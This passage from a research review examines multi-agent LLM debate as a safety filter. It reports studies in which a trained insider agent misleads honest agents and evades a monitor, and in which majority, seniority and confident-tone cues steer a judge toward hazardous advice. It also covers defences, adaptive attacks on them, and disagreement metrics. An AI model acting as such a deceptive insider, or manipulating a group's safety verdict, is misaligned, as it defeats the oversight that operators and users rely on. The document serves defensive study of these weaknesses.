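Three honest agents running on Qwen3.5-9B debated with the insider, which ran on the smaller Qwen3-4B. The questions were 400 multiple-choice items from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and the insider had a particular wrong answer to promote for each one. The honest agents submitted their final answers after three rounds of debate. Only their answers counted, so the insider could lower accuracy only by persuading them. Ju and colleagues repeated the experiment three times.

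The honest agents' accuracy fell from 68.9% without an attack to 25.4% with the trained insider. The strongest earlier attack that Ju and colleagues reproduced lowered accuracy to 42.8%, and their version of Kraidia and colleagues' attack lowered it to 56.4%. In one transcript, an honest agent correctly added 1, 2, 3 and 4 to get 10, then changed its answer to 12 after reading the insider's message.

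One of the three honest agents had instructions to be extremely suggestible, which made the attack easier. But that agent can't account for the whole fall in accuracy, because even if it got every question wrong, the other two averaged no more than about 38%.

Most of the drop in accuracy came from training the insider. An untrained copy of the same model, instructed to mislead the group, lowered accuracy only to 61.0%. Tests like Liu and colleagues', which create an insider just by replacing an agent's instructions, may therefore understate what a well-resourced attacker can do.

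The trained insider was also hard to spot. A monitor using the same model as the honest agents read each finished debate and named the agent it considered hostile, if any. It identified the insider in 13.0% of attacked debates but accused some agent in 20.5% of debates that had no attacker, so its accusations were close to useless against this insider. It had identified the strongest earlier attacker 58.7% of the time.

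Ju and colleagues then tried four defences:

| Defence | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.9% | 25.4% |
| Confidence-based control of messages | 67.9% | 32.3% |
| Filtering of messages by meaning | 68.3% | 36.8% |
| Filtering adapted from numerical consensus | 68.4% | 46.1% |
| Adversarial training | 71.3% | 68.8% |

The first three restrict which messages influence an agent, and they recover less than half of the lost accuracy. The last retrains the honest agents. At points in the debates where the insider was attacking, Ju and colleagues sampled several replies from the honest agents' model, then trained the model to prefer replies that matched its answer in the same debate without an attacker. The training also worked against the strongest earlier attack, which it had not included, and left accuracy at 68.1%.

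The training rewards consistency, whether or not the original answer was right. In a safety filter, this might preserve an initial decision to allow something harmful as well as a correct refusal. Accuracy without an attack rose slightly, so making the agents harder to persuade evidently didn't hurt their performance much. That fits the earlier theory and experiments in which discussion added little to independent votes.

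The second task was a game in which the agents tried to settle on the same number between 0 and 20 within ten rounds. The three honest agents succeeded in 45.8% of games without an attack and 14.0% with the trained insider. Even an insider that declared random numbers lowered the success rate to 30.4%. This resembles an attack on a system that refuses only when every agent agrees, where an insider can prevent refusal by keeping the honest agents from agreeing.

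In variations on the game, the attack failed when the honest agents ran on Gemma-3-12B. It also failed when only one honest agent could read the insider's messages, but it remained effective in larger groups. If a filter's agents voted without reading one another's messages, an insider could not persuade them and would have only its vote, but the system would no longer be a debate.

Ju and colleagues' agents answered multiple-choice questions and agreed on numbers, and Kraidia and colleagues mainly measured accuracy. Neither study measured how often an insider can talk a group out of refusing a harmful request. Safety training might make refusals harder to change than answers to chemistry questions. But refusals could also be easier to change, because an agent can check a sum, while whether a request is harmless is often a matter of judgement. The closest evidence is Chern and colleagues'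 older experiment, in which a harmful partner made other agents' answers more toxic. It therefore seems reasonable to expect some effect on refusals, but its size is unknown.

### Majorities, titles and confident language

A judge that reads a debate can be swayed even if every agent follows its instructions. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues studied an agent that makes a final decision after hearing from its peers. Its accuracy fell when there were more adversarial peers, when the peers were more capable, and when their arguments were longer.

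*When Debate Amplifies Risk* applies the same idea to safety. Its test, SafeConflict-Bias, has 100 cases in which a user asks a question and the retrieved documents disagree. Each case includes safe guidance, a hazardous recommendation, a document on reducing the risk, and a distraction. In one case, a database administrator needs to keep an old system working. The safe document requires a modern encryption protocol, a forum post recommends going back to an insecure one, and the document on reducing the risk describes a gateway that would avoid the problem.

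Five agents state their positions privately, challenge one another, and then revise their views. A judge decides whether to give a safe answer, refuse, or adopt the hazardous recommendation. The danger is bad advice to an innocent user, so this differs somewhat from testing whether a group can resist a malicious request.

The researchers ran each case under seven conditions with each of four models, for a total of 700 debates per model. The figures below are for DeepSeek's chat model. The last column shows results with a set of repairs called RiskTrace-Debias.

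| Condition | Agents on the unsafe side, of five | Unsafe, 3 agents | Unsafe, 5 agents | Unsafe, 5 agents with repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Unsafe minority | 1 | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Unsafe majority | 3 | 68% | 100% | 2% |
| Safe authority | 2 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Unsafe authority | 2 | 14% | 86% | 0% |
| Balanced confidence | 2 | 0% | 6% | 0% |
| Confident unsafe agents | 2 | 33% | 100% | 0% |

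"Unsafe" is the share of cases in which the judge adopted the hazardous recommendation. In the authority conditions, one agent had a senior title, such as policy lead. In the confident condition, the unsafe agents wrote with certainty while the safe agents hedged.

The other models were similarly vulnerable. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-32B also reached 100% in their worst condition, and Qwen-plus reached 87%.

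A single model that read the same documents without debate never adopted the hazardous recommendation, so debate could not improve on its result. Debate matched that result when the group was neutral, but the test can't show whether debate would help on cases that the single model gets wrong.

### Did only the social cues change?

The group as a whole had the same documents in both conditions, but they were distributed differently among the agents. One agent had the hazardous document in the neutral condition, while three had it and argued for it in the unsafe-majority condition. The conditions therefore differed in more than social cues, although the researchers say that they varied only those and kept the question and documents fixed.

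The rise from 0% to 100% occurred when most of the debate favoured the hazard. It can't be attributed to conformity alone, because the judge also read more hazardous arguments and fewer safe ones. The researchers could have separated these effects by keeping the arguments the same and changing only how many agents appeared to support each one.

The authority result has a different problem, because the other agents had instructions to acknowledge the senior agent and defer to it. A title alone might have had much less influence. The distribution of documents probably explains little of the result, since the balanced-confidence condition had the same two agents on the unsafe side and an unsafe rate of only 6%. The rise from 6% to 86% must come mostly from the title, the instruction to defer, or both.

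The comparison for confidence is the cleanest. Both conditions had two agents on the unsafe side, but the unsafe rate was 6% when every agent wrote in a measured tone and 100% when the unsafe agents sounded certain and the safe ones cautious. This does look like a failure to separate tone from evidence. But both sides' tone changed, so it isn't clear how much of the increase came from the unsafe agents' certainty and how much from the safe agents' hedging.

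The results contradict the hope that larger groups are automatically safer. But going from three agents to five also added arguments and lengthened the debate from nine turns to fifteen, so the results don't show that group size itself reduced safety.

Some of the paper's tables also disagree. In the main results, five agents in a three-phase debate under an unsafe majority produced 100% unsafe decisions and no unreadable verdicts. A supplementary table gives the following figures for one, two and three rounds:

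| Rounds | Unsafe decisions, majority | Unreadable verdicts, majority | Unsafe decisions, authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 0% | 54% |
| 2 | 90% | 6% | 47% |
| 3 | 23% | 76% | 33% |

The fall to 23% is not a recovery, because nearly all of the readable verdicts were still unsafe. But the table conflicts with the main results if its three rounds are the standard three phases. The effect of authority is especially uncertain because it ranges from 33% to 86% depending on the table.

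The evidence that a one-sided debate can overturn a safe verdict seems strong, though the exact percentages are less certain. The effect appears in all four models and, for the majority condition, in most versions of the experiment.

### Fixing a verdict before the debate

The repairs in *When Debate Amplifies Risk* change what the judge reads and when. The main one addresses majority pressure by having the judge record a provisional verdict before it reads the debate. The judge bases this verdict only on the question and the documents, which it first sorts into safe, hazardous, risk-reducing and irrelevant.

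With the full set of repairs, the worst rate of unsafe decisions was 2% or less for all four models in the paper's main results. The same set gave 5% on DeepSeek's model in the component tests and 0% in another comparison. All three results are far below 100%, but the differences between them suggest that a change of a few percentage points in these tests means little.

The component tests removed or strengthened one part at a time. The figures are the percentage points that each kind of pressure added to the rate of unsafe decisions.

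| Version | Majority | Authority | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All repairs | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| No verdict before the debate | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Identities and titles visible | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| No record of how the risk spread | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Strict consistency gate | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing the early verdict had the clearest effect, but the system without it was at only 16 points, compared with 100 for the unrepaired debate. Something else must account for much of the difference. One possibility is the judge's new instructions not to treat the number of supporters, their seniority or their confidence as evidence.

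Instructions alone were not a good enough fix, though. When the researchers told the ordinary judge to resist social pressure, unsafe decisions fell to zero, but up to 81% of its verdicts became unreadable.

### Hiding who is speaking

The second repair is meant to counter misleading job titles and a confident tone. It replaces the agents' names with neutral labels, removes their titles, and cuts phrases that announce certainty or claim a consensus. It keeps the arguments and the references to documents.

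Once the other repairs were in place, masking made little measurable difference. Removing it raised the rate in the authority condition by one percentage point, or one case in a hundred. The component tests never used masking alone, so they don't show how well it would protect an otherwise ordinary judge.

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, studied a simpler kind of identity, which is whether an agent knows that an answer is its own or a peer's. They define two quantities for an agent $i$ and a peer $j$ who disagreed in the previous round:

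$$\text{Conformity} = \Pr(y_{i,t} = y_{j,t-1} \mid y_{i,t-1} \ne y_{j,t-1})$$

$$\text{Obstinacy} = \Pr(y_{i,t} = y_{i,t-1} \mid y_{i,t-1} \ne y_{j,t-1})$$

Here $y_{i,t}$ is agent $i$'s answer in round $t$. Conformity is the chance that the agent adopts the peer's answer, and obstinacy is the chance that it keeps its own.

They extend the earlier model in which an agent adds weight to each answer it reads. The agent now adds $w_i$ to its own previous answer and $w_j$ to the peer's. If $a_{\text{own}}$ and $a_{\text{peer}}$ are the weights that it already gave those answers, and $A$ is the total weight on all answers after the update, then

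$$\text{Conformity} - \text{Obstinacy} = \frac{(a_{\text{peer}} - a_{\text{own}}) + (w_j - w_i)}{A}$$

The first bracket represents what the agent already believed, and the second represents bias towards a speaker.

Suppose an agent gives weight 3 to refusing a request and 1 to complying. In the last round it refused and its peer complied. If it adds 3 to the weight of each answer, the weights become 6 and 4, and it refuses again with probability 0.6. If it instead adds 1 to its own answer and 5 to the peer's, the weights become 4 and 6, and the probability of refusing falls to 0.4, even though the peer's argument is the same.

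To correct this, Choi and colleagues remove the labels, so that an agent can't tell which answer was its own. They tested the change in groups of five copies of a model, with each agent reading one peer's answer. With the labels in place, conformity usually exceeded obstinacy across the four models and three question sets, though the reverse was true for Mistral-7B on school mathematics. For Qwen2.5-32B on a general knowledge test, removing the labels reduced the gap between conformity and obstinacy from 0.608 to 0.024. Copies of one model should on average have as much confidence in a peer's answer as in their own, so the gap in an unbiased group should be close to zero.

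A gap near zero means that the agents treat the two answers alike, but they may still choose the wrong one. Anonymity might stop a refusing agent from giving way merely because a peer complied, but it might also make a complying agent less willing to adopt a peer's refusal. In Yang and colleagues' mixed groups, answers became safer because complying agents adopted their peers' refusals.

Anonymity also leaves the number of arguments on each side unchanged, so if three of five agents recommend a hazard, they are still the majority. Choi and colleagues' method therefore addresses only part of the failure in SafeConflict-Bias, and it makes sense that the larger set of repairs adds an early verdict.

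### A gate between the debate and the verdict

The last repair, a consistency gate, limits when the debate can change the judge's verdict. The judge compares the masked debate with its earlier verdict. It may accept a recommendation that the verdict ruled out only if the agents cite checkable evidence that the judge hadn't considered. Otherwise, the earlier verdict stands. A strict version of the gate reduced unsafe decisions to zero in every condition.

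This good result has a fairly simple explanation. The single model was right about the hazard in every case before the debate began, so a system that strictly enforces its first verdict will also score well, because doing so makes the debate almost irrelevant. Pressure still had an effect even with the ordinary repairs, since the judge disregarded the safe minority in 39% of the cases with an unsafe majority. Losing that dissent could also matter for monitoring.

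The published experiments show that the gate blocks repetition and bluster, with no reported increase in needless refusals, but they don't measure how often debate corrects a wrong first verdict. To show that the repaired debate is worth having, researchers would need to test cases in which the first verdict is wrong and another agent has the evidence to correct it. The gate should let that evidence through while still blocking the rest.

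### Attackers who know the repair

A defence can look strong against a fixed attack and fail when the attacker adapts to it. *When Debate Amplifies Risk* discusses an attacker who conveys authority through the style of an argument, which removing job titles wouldn't hide. The paper argues that the consistency gate would still keep unsafe decisions near zero because style can't supply the required evidence. That is plausible, but the researchers didn't test it. Ju and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't retrain their insider against any of their defences either.

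An adaptive attacker would probably try to control the evidence instead of swaying the debate. An early verdict is only as reliable as the documents it is based on, and the threat model in *When Debate Amplifies Risk* assumes that the attacker can't alter them. In Liu and colleagues' case of the planted bill, the single agent resisted the planted instruction, so an early verdict might have prevented the payment. But a better forgery could have misled both the single agent and the group.

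Debate filters face a similar problem if the judge records its verdict after reading only the user's request, because a jailbreak in that request can influence the verdict before any other agent speaks. The consistency gate would then keep the mistaken verdict in place even if another agent noticed the mistake, unless that agent could point to something the judge had missed. Hiding the request and showing only the draft answer, as Zeng and colleagues did, would reduce this risk, though the user's prompt still shapes the draft. A fair test would give attackers repeated access to the complete filter, with the early verdict and the gate in place, and count how many harmful answers they obtained.

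## How is disagreement among the agents measured?

Transcript divergence is a general name for any measure of how far the agents' positions or texts differ within a debate, or change between rounds. One example is a consistency gate, which checks whether a debate has departed from the judge's first verdict. The measures need different data, and two of them can give opposite results for the same debate.

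### Splits in the verdicts

The simplest measures need only a verdict from each agent. Suppose five agents consider a request, and three vote to refuse while two vote to answer. If $p_v$ is the share of agents that chose verdict $v$, the entropy of the vote is

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log_2 p_v$$

The entropy of the agents' verdicts is zero when they all agree and one bit when two verdicts get equal shares. For the 60/40 split here, it is $-0.6\log_2 0.6 - 0.4\log_2 0.4 = 0.97$ bits.

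Pairwise disagreement is the share of pairs that voted differently. If $k$ of $n$ agents refuse, it is

$$D = \frac{k(n-k)}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Three refusals and two answers make six opposed pairs out of ten, so $D = 0.6$.

Both measures work with any model, but they are coarse. Five agents choosing between answering and refusing can split only 5–0, 4–1 or 3–2, which gives entropies of 0, 0.72 and 0.97 and pairwise disagreements of 0, 0.4 and 0.6. Neither measure reflects the agents' reasons or shows which side is larger, so three answers and two refusals give the same values as two answers and three refusals.

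In a debate between different models, it may also be useful to know where the disagreement comes from. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026), a study of image classifiers, divides the average disagreement between model families by the average disagreement within them. In a debate with several copies each of two models, a ratio near 1 would suggest that the second model adds little variety beyond the chance variation among copies of the same model.

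Lin and colleagues also used Cohen's kappa to compare safety judges with one another. Kappa can help a developer choose agents whose judgments differ, but it requires a set of cases and can't measure disagreement on a single request.

### Spread of risk scores

If agents give risk scores, the simplest measure is the range:

$$r = \max_i s_i - \min_i s_i$$

The range does not show where the scores fall on the scale. Lin and colleagues counted scores of 1–4 as safe, 5–6 as suspicious and 7–10 as unsafe, and sent answers for further human review when the range exceeded two points. Scores of 7, 8 and 10 therefore triggered a review even though all three meant "unsafe". Scores of 4, 5 and 6 did not, even though the first meant "safe" and the other two "suspicious". The rule does catch every conflict between safe and unsafe scores, because those bands are at least three points apart.

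Range is also a reliable measure of disagreement only if the agents use the scale in the same way. An agent that habitually scores two points higher than the others will create a spread on every request. Subtracting each agent's usual score would help, but a developer needs past cases to estimate that score.

*The impact of multi-agent debate protocols on debate quality* (2026) measures how far agents' numerical forecasts converge, using the variance $\sigma^2$ between agents in the first round and the last round $T$:

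$$\text{consensus formation} = \frac{\sigma_1^2 - \sigma_T^2}{\sigma_1^2}$$

The same formula works for risk scores. If three agents start at 2, 5 and 8 and end at 8, 8 and 7, consensus formation is 0.96. It is also 0.96 if they end at 2, 2 and 3, so the measure doesn't show whether the agents recognised a danger or persuaded each other to dismiss it.

### Divergence between probabilities

An agent that is 51% in favour of refusing casts the same vote as one that is 99% in favour. *Beyond Top-Class Agreement* (2023) makes this objection to comparing only the top choices of image classifiers, and proposes comparing their full probabilities instead. A common way to do so is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If agent $i$ has probabilities $P_i$ and the group's average is $\bar P$, then

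$$D_{\text{JS}} = H(\bar P) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} H(P_i)$$

The first term is the uncertainty of the pooled opinion, and the second is the average of the agents' individual uncertainties. Subtracting the second from the first leaves the uncertainty that comes from differences between the agents.

Suppose three agents would refuse a request with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2. The average probability is 0.633, which has an entropy of 0.95 bits. The agents' individual entropies are 0.47, 0.72 and 0.72 bits, which average 0.64. The divergence is the difference between 0.95 and 0.64, about 0.31 bits, on a scale from 0 to 1 for two options.

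In the next table, each agent votes for the option it considers more likely.

| Probabilities of refusing | Vote | Pairwise disagreement | Entropy of the average | Jensen–Shannon divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 | 2 refuse, 1 answers | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.31 |
| 0.51, 0.51, 0.49 | 2 refuse, 1 answers | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.0003 |
| 0.99, 0.9, 0.55 | all refuse | 0 | 0.69 | 0.18 |
| 0.55, 0.55, 0.55 | all refuse | 0 | 0.99 | 0 |

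The first two groups cast the same votes, but the agents in the second hardly disagree. The third group is unanimous, although one of its agents nearly voted the other way. In the fourth, the agents are all unsure but agree with one another, so a developer who looked only at the divergence would miss the uncertainty.

Pairwise disagreement is still sometimes the relevant measure, because a filter acts on decisions. *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (2026), which compares the two measures for a different kind of model, notes that pairwise disagreement misses differences that don't change the top choice but does measure disagreement at the level of decisions.

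*CUSP* (2026) calculates the divergence after each round and can give some agents more weight than others. It also warns that a low value doesn't mean the agents are correct, since they may all favour the same wrong answer.

An agent can state the probabilities in its reply, as the debaters in *Multi-Agent Collaborative Intelligence* (Chang and Chang, 2025) do for possible diagnoses. This works with any model, but the stated number is generated text and may not match how often the model would actually refuse. Alternatively, a program can read the probabilities the model assigns to its next token (a word or part of a word) when it has to choose between "refuse" and "answer", but some commercial services don't provide these.

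*Probability is Not Enough* (2026) makes more use of token probabilities. Two models read the same fixed text, and a program counts the positions where their predictions for the next token diverge strongly. If the probabilities of the model being studied are unavailable, the method uses two other models from a single family, assuming that their disagreements also provide information about the studied model's reasoning. The count may include positions where the models differ only in phrasing.

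Measured disagreement also depends on when the measurement is taken. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had groups of two or three models debate 50 opinion questions and recorded the token probabilities of two open models. Qwen3.8-27B's probability for its chosen option averaged 45.9% when it had seen only the question, and 93.0% at the next reading, when the text included its own answer. Qian attributes the increase to the model having stated an answer, and excludes it from the measurements of debate. If it were included, two agents that began close to 50% could look certain and deeply divided after one turn.

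### Distance between texts

Agents in an answer-revising debate may write only paragraphs, with no verdicts or scores. One option is to convert each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that a model calculates so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The distance between embeddings $u$ and $v$ is then usually

$$d(u,v) = 1 - \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}$$

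Counting shared words is cheaper but registers every change of phrasing. Chang and Chang compare the evidence that two debaters cite instead. If $E_A$ and $E_B$ are the sets of passages, the overlap is

$$O = \frac{|E_A \cap E_B|}{|E_A \cup E_B|}$$

Some work measures evidence overlap separately from disagreement because two agents can reach the same verdict from different evidence, or opposite verdicts from the same evidence. *DiscoUQ* (2026) also records evidence overlap, along with how late in their reasoning the agents diverge.

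Semantic entropy, which *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced, groups texts by meaning before measuring their variety. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, used it to detect answers that a model had more or less made up. They sampled ten answers to each question from one model and put two answers in the same group if each implied the other. "Paris" and "It's Paris" therefore counted as one answer to a question about the capital of France. If $P(c \mid x)$ is the total probability of the answers to question $x$ that fall in group $c$, semantic entropy is

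$$SE(x) = -\sum_c P(c \mid x)\log P(c \mid x)$$

When the probabilities aren't available, the share of answers in each group can replace $P(c \mid x)$. Farquhar and colleagues found this worked about as well. A developer could apply this version to the agents' replies, although five replies give a rougher estimate than ten. *CoE* (2026) is designed for several models and combines each model's semantic entropy with the divergence between models.

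The grouping can be too fine. In one example from Farquhar and colleagues, the answers "1998" and "1 October 1998" fell into different groups, so the method wrongly flagged the model as uncertain. Longer texts are harder to group because they make many claims and may agree on only some, so for short biographies, Farquhar's team extracted each factual claim and tested it with separate questions. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compared groupings made by implication and by embeddings with a person's groupings, and neither method reproduced them exactly.

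Semantic entropy can overstate disagreement when agents refuse a harmful request. Suppose three agents decline to explain how to make a toxic gas. One just says no, another describes the danger to neighbours, and the third gives the number of a crisis line. Their verdicts are identical, so the entropy of the vote is zero. But no two replies imply each other, so a strict grouping by meaning puts each in its own group and gives a semantic entropy of $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits. Grouping the replies only by whether they refuse would solve the problem, but it would be equivalent to counting verdicts.

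The opposite error, missing a real disagreement, is more dangerous. Two long answers might share nearly every sentence, while only one contains the detail that makes it harmful. Their embeddings would probably be close together, even though a filter should block one and pass the other.

### Movement between rounds

Suppose that the five agents from the first example discuss the request, and by the last round all five answer it. Entropy and pairwise disagreement are then both zero, indicating perfect agreement. Entropy falls from 0.97 bits in the first round to 0 in the last, but it would fall by the same amount if the two agents that answered at first had joined the three that refused.

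To see the direction, one has to follow each agent. If $v_{i,t}$ is agent $i$'s verdict in round $t$, the share that moved from refusing to answering by the last round $T$ is

$$M_{\text{refuse}\to\text{answer}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[v_{i,1}=\text{refuse},\; v_{i,T}=\text{answer}]$$

The bracket is 1 for an agent that made this move and 0 for any other. Here the share is 60%, and the share that moved the other way is zero. Entropy can also stay the same when agents move. If one refusing agent and one answering agent swap sides, 40% of the agents have moved but the entropy is still 0.97 bits.

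Such a share depends on what it is measured against. In the example, the agents that gave up a refusal were 60% of all agents but 100% of those that had refused. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) reports that at least one agent changed position in 66.7% of one model's debates on a set of questions. The rate for each agent can be much lower than that. If three agents each switch 30% of the time, independently, about 66% of debates will contain a switch.

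*Unanimity Without Persuasion* (Shu, 2026) reports a real case much like the example. Seven models from seven providers judged whether programs were correct, first alone and then over three rounds of debate. On the 291 programs for which every judge gave a readable verdict in every round, unanimity rose from 39.5% to 95.2% after one round and 99.3% after three. The majority's accuracy rose only from 91.8% to 92.4%, and by the end every wrong majority verdict was unanimous. When a judge changed its verdict in the first round and the other judges had a majority view, it moved towards that majority 96.3% of the time.

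Some of this movement came from the judges reconsidering on their own. When Shu asked them to look again without showing them anyone else's verdict, unanimity rose from 43.2% to 83.6% on a similar set of programs, a rise about four fifths as large as in the full debate. Measuring the effect of discussion therefore requires a comparison in which the agents answer twice without discussion.

Missing verdicts can also distort the results. Shu dropped a program once any judge gave an unreadable reply. Of the programs dropped by the first debate round, 31.1% had begun with a 4–3 split, compared with 3.7% of those kept. Comparing all 600 programs before the debate with only those that remained afterwards would have exaggerated the rise in unanimity by about 13 percentage points.

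Some researchers track other quantities from round to round. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) records how often all the agents agree and how often at least half do. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) records the entropy of the agents' stances and how many of the facts they started with survive. Tracking the surviving facts is useful because a group can keep its verdict while losing the evidence for it.

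### Disagreement on instruction

All of these measures can register disagreement that the designer built into the agents' roles. If a critic must object to every text and a defender must defend every text, their verdicts always differ, so pairwise disagreement is always 1, whether or not the text is harmful.

Bayes' rule shows how much an objection should change one's estimate:

$$\text{new odds of harm} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{\Pr(\text{objection} \mid \text{harmful})}{\Pr(\text{objection} \mid \text{harmless})}$$

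A critic that is free to agree might object to 80% of harmful texts and 20% of harmless ones, so its objection multiplies the odds that a text is harmful by 4. If the critic always objects, its objection leaves those odds unchanged. Only the quality of its arguments is then informative, as with CourtGuard's attacker.

Qian measured how easily instructions produce disagreement by having each model label how far it agreed with the message it was answering. When models were told to seek common ground, between 70.7% and 96.3% of replies reported strong agreement, depending on the group. When they were told to test every position and not concede without a good reason, 9.5% to 19.3% did. The models changed their own answers in only about 4% to 5% of turns, so disagreement with one another's messages is evidently a different measure from difference in positions.

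In a further test, Qian privately told one model to argue against its partner's central conclusion. That model then reported disagreement in every reply, whereas 52.3% of replies at the same points in ordinary debates had reported strong agreement. The partner also became more argumentative, reporting mild disagreement in 76.0% of its replies, up from 25.7%. But the partner changed its answer in only 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% without the forced opposition. Counting objections would have shown a large difference between the two kinds of debate, although their effects on the partner's answers were nearly the same.

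The opinion questions had no correct answers and didn't involve refusals, so the rates may differ for harmful requests, but the distinction should still apply. A developer can largely avoid the problem by collecting each agent's verdict before assigning roles, or by asking each agent for a private verdict separate from the argument it has to make.

Changing the agents' instructions during a debate can also create artificial agreement. Chang and Chang first tell agents to challenge each other aggressively, then shift the instructions towards building on points of agreement once progress stalls. Any later fall in divergence may partly reflect the new instructions.

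### Setting a threshold

A program that acts on disagreement needs a cut-off, such as "send the request to a person if the divergence is at least 0.3 bits". No value is right in general, so a developer has to choose one using cases that people have labelled:

1. Run the debate on a set of harmful and harmless requests and record the measure for each.
2. For each possible cut-off, count the harmful requests it flags and the harmless ones it flags by mistake.
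3. Choose the cut-off with the best balance, given the cost of each error.
4. Test that cut-off on new cases, since the first set will flatter it.

Suppose a developer measures pairwise disagreement among five agents on eight requests and flags any request that scores at or above a cut-off. The four harmful requests score 0.6, 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and the four harmless ones score 0.4, 0, 0 and 0. A cut-off of 0.6 flags two harmful requests and no harmless ones, and lowering it to 0.4 flags one more of each. The agents were unanimous on the last harmful request, so any cut-off low enough to catch it would flag all eight requests.

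The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) summarises a measure's performance over all cut-offs. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request has a higher reading than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. In the example, the harmful request has the higher reading in 11 of the 16 possible pairs and ties in four, so the AUROC is $(11 + 2)/16 = 0.81$. A perfect measure scores 1 and a useless one 0.5. A score below 0.5 would mean that harmful requests tend to produce less disagreement than harmless ones, as might happen if a jailbreak fooled every agent.

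Despite an AUROC of 0.81, one harmful request in four was undetectable. The AUROC also doesn't indicate which cut-off to use or reflect how rare harmful requests are. A cut-off chosen for one group of agents may not suit another, because adding an agent, changing a persona or replacing a model can shift the usual level of disagreement.

### Confidence and the quality of an argument

The probabilities an agent assigns to the words in its argument can also indicate doubt. In *The Confident Liar*, Keramati, Cheok and colleagues (2026) set out to compare this kind of confidence with a judge's rating of the argument's quality and with whether the debate ends in the right answer.

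In this design, a Constructor argues for a position, an Auditor looks for faults in the argument, and a Synthesizer reads both and gives the final answer. Confidence is calculated from the log-probability of each token, $\ell_t = \log p(w_t \mid w_{<t}, x)$, where $w_t$ is the token, $w_{<t}$ is the text before it and $x$ is the task. These log-probabilities are averaged over all or part of the reply, and their variability and trend are also calculated.

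A separate judge gives each argument three ratings from 1 to 3, for following instructions, justifying claims and using specific evidence. The ratings add up to a score between 3 and 9, but a critical failure, such as invented evidence or a serious contradiction, sets the score to 0.

Keramati and colleagues planned to use essay scoring, mathematics and factual questions, but their results cover only essay scoring. GPT-4o-mini wrote the arguments and GPT-5-mini judged them. The first four rows give rank correlations with confidence. A rank correlation measures how closely two orderings match.

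| Judge's rating | Constructor | Auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 0.384 | 0.170 |
| Justification | 0.319 | 0.231 |
| Use of evidence | 0.289 | 0.103 |
| Total score | 0.350 | 0.202 |
| Critical failure (AUROC) | 0.804 | 0.634 |

The correlations average 0.335 for the Constructor and 0.177 for the Auditor. Both are weak, and they are probably somewhat too high, because each is the strongest found among many ways of summarising the log-probabilities. Confidence was more useful for spotting the Constructor's critical failures, with an AUROC of 0.804.

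The signals diverged most clearly for the Auditor. In the middle of the replies, its average token probability was also about 0.05 lower than the Constructor's. Keramati and colleagues suggest that a critic has more possible directions to choose from than a supporter. If so, their assigned roles also cause part of the gap in confidence between the two, and a single cut-off for both would flag the critic too often.

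They also define three kinds of conflict between the signals: a confident argument that the judge rates poorly, a good argument followed by a wrong answer, and a hesitant argument followed by a correct answer. The first is the "confident liar" of the title. They don't report how often any of these occurred, or how well confidence or the judge's score predicted a correct answer. The results therefore link confidence only to another model's rating of the argument, in debates about school essays.

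## Does disagreement warn of harm?

An operator who sees agents disagree in a debate could infer that the request is harmful, that reasonable people would differ over it, or that someone is attacking the system. Each inference needs its own evidence.

### Harm, dispute and attack

To show that disagreement between agents is a sign of harmful requests, a researcher needs to find more disagreement on requests that people have labelled harmful than on those labelled harmless. Measuring disagreement should also identify harmful requests better than simply counting refusals, because a filter can already use that count.

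To show that agents disagree when a request is disputed among people, a researcher needs several people's independent opinions of each request. If they do, the agents should disagree about the same requests as the people, whether or not those requests are harmful.

To show that disagreement marks an attack, researchers need to compare the same harmful requests with and without a jailbreak, or the same debates with and without an insider. Otherwise, a detector based on disagreement could score well just by responding to dangerous subjects. Testing it on harmless requests with unusual framing, such as role-play, would show whether it is only reacting to style.

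Simple arithmetic makes the claim about dispute the most plausible of the three. If copies of a model each refuse a request with probability $p$, independently, then any two of them disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$. This probability is highest, at 0.5, when $p$ is 0.5, and falls to 0.095 when $p$ is 0.05 or 0.95. The agents therefore rarely disagree about a blunt request for a poison recipe, which nearly all refuse, or a cake recipe, which nearly all provide. They disagree most about borderline requests, such as the earlier question about cleaning products. Some borderline requests are harmful, but disagreement doesn't distinguish them from the harmless ones.

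### Posts that people disagree about

The best evidence for any of the claims comes from content moderation. *Knowing When to Escalate* (Wawer and Chudziak, 2026) tested whether the way agents disagree can identify posts that a person should review. Wawer and Chudziak set cut-offs using 200 posts from the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, a public collection that keeps each annotator's rating, and tested the method on 1,000.

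Five copies of GPT-5.4-Nano, a small OpenAI model, each decided whether to keep or remove a post and gave reasons. Their personas emphasised harm, context, community norms, free expression and the law. The agents never read one another's answers, so the results concern what a developer could measure before a debate begins.

Wawer and Chudziak counted the verdicts as agreeing if at least four of the five matched, and the reasons as similar if the average cosine similarity between their embeddings was at least 0.72. Combining these two criteria gives four patterns. In the table, human disagreement is the spread of the annotators' ratings, scaled from 0 to 1.

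| Agents' verdicts | Agents' reasons | Posts | Average human disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | Different | 197 | 0.34 |
| Agree | Similar | 41 | 0.59 |
| Split | Different | 635 | 0.73 |
| Split | Similar | 127 | 0.81 |

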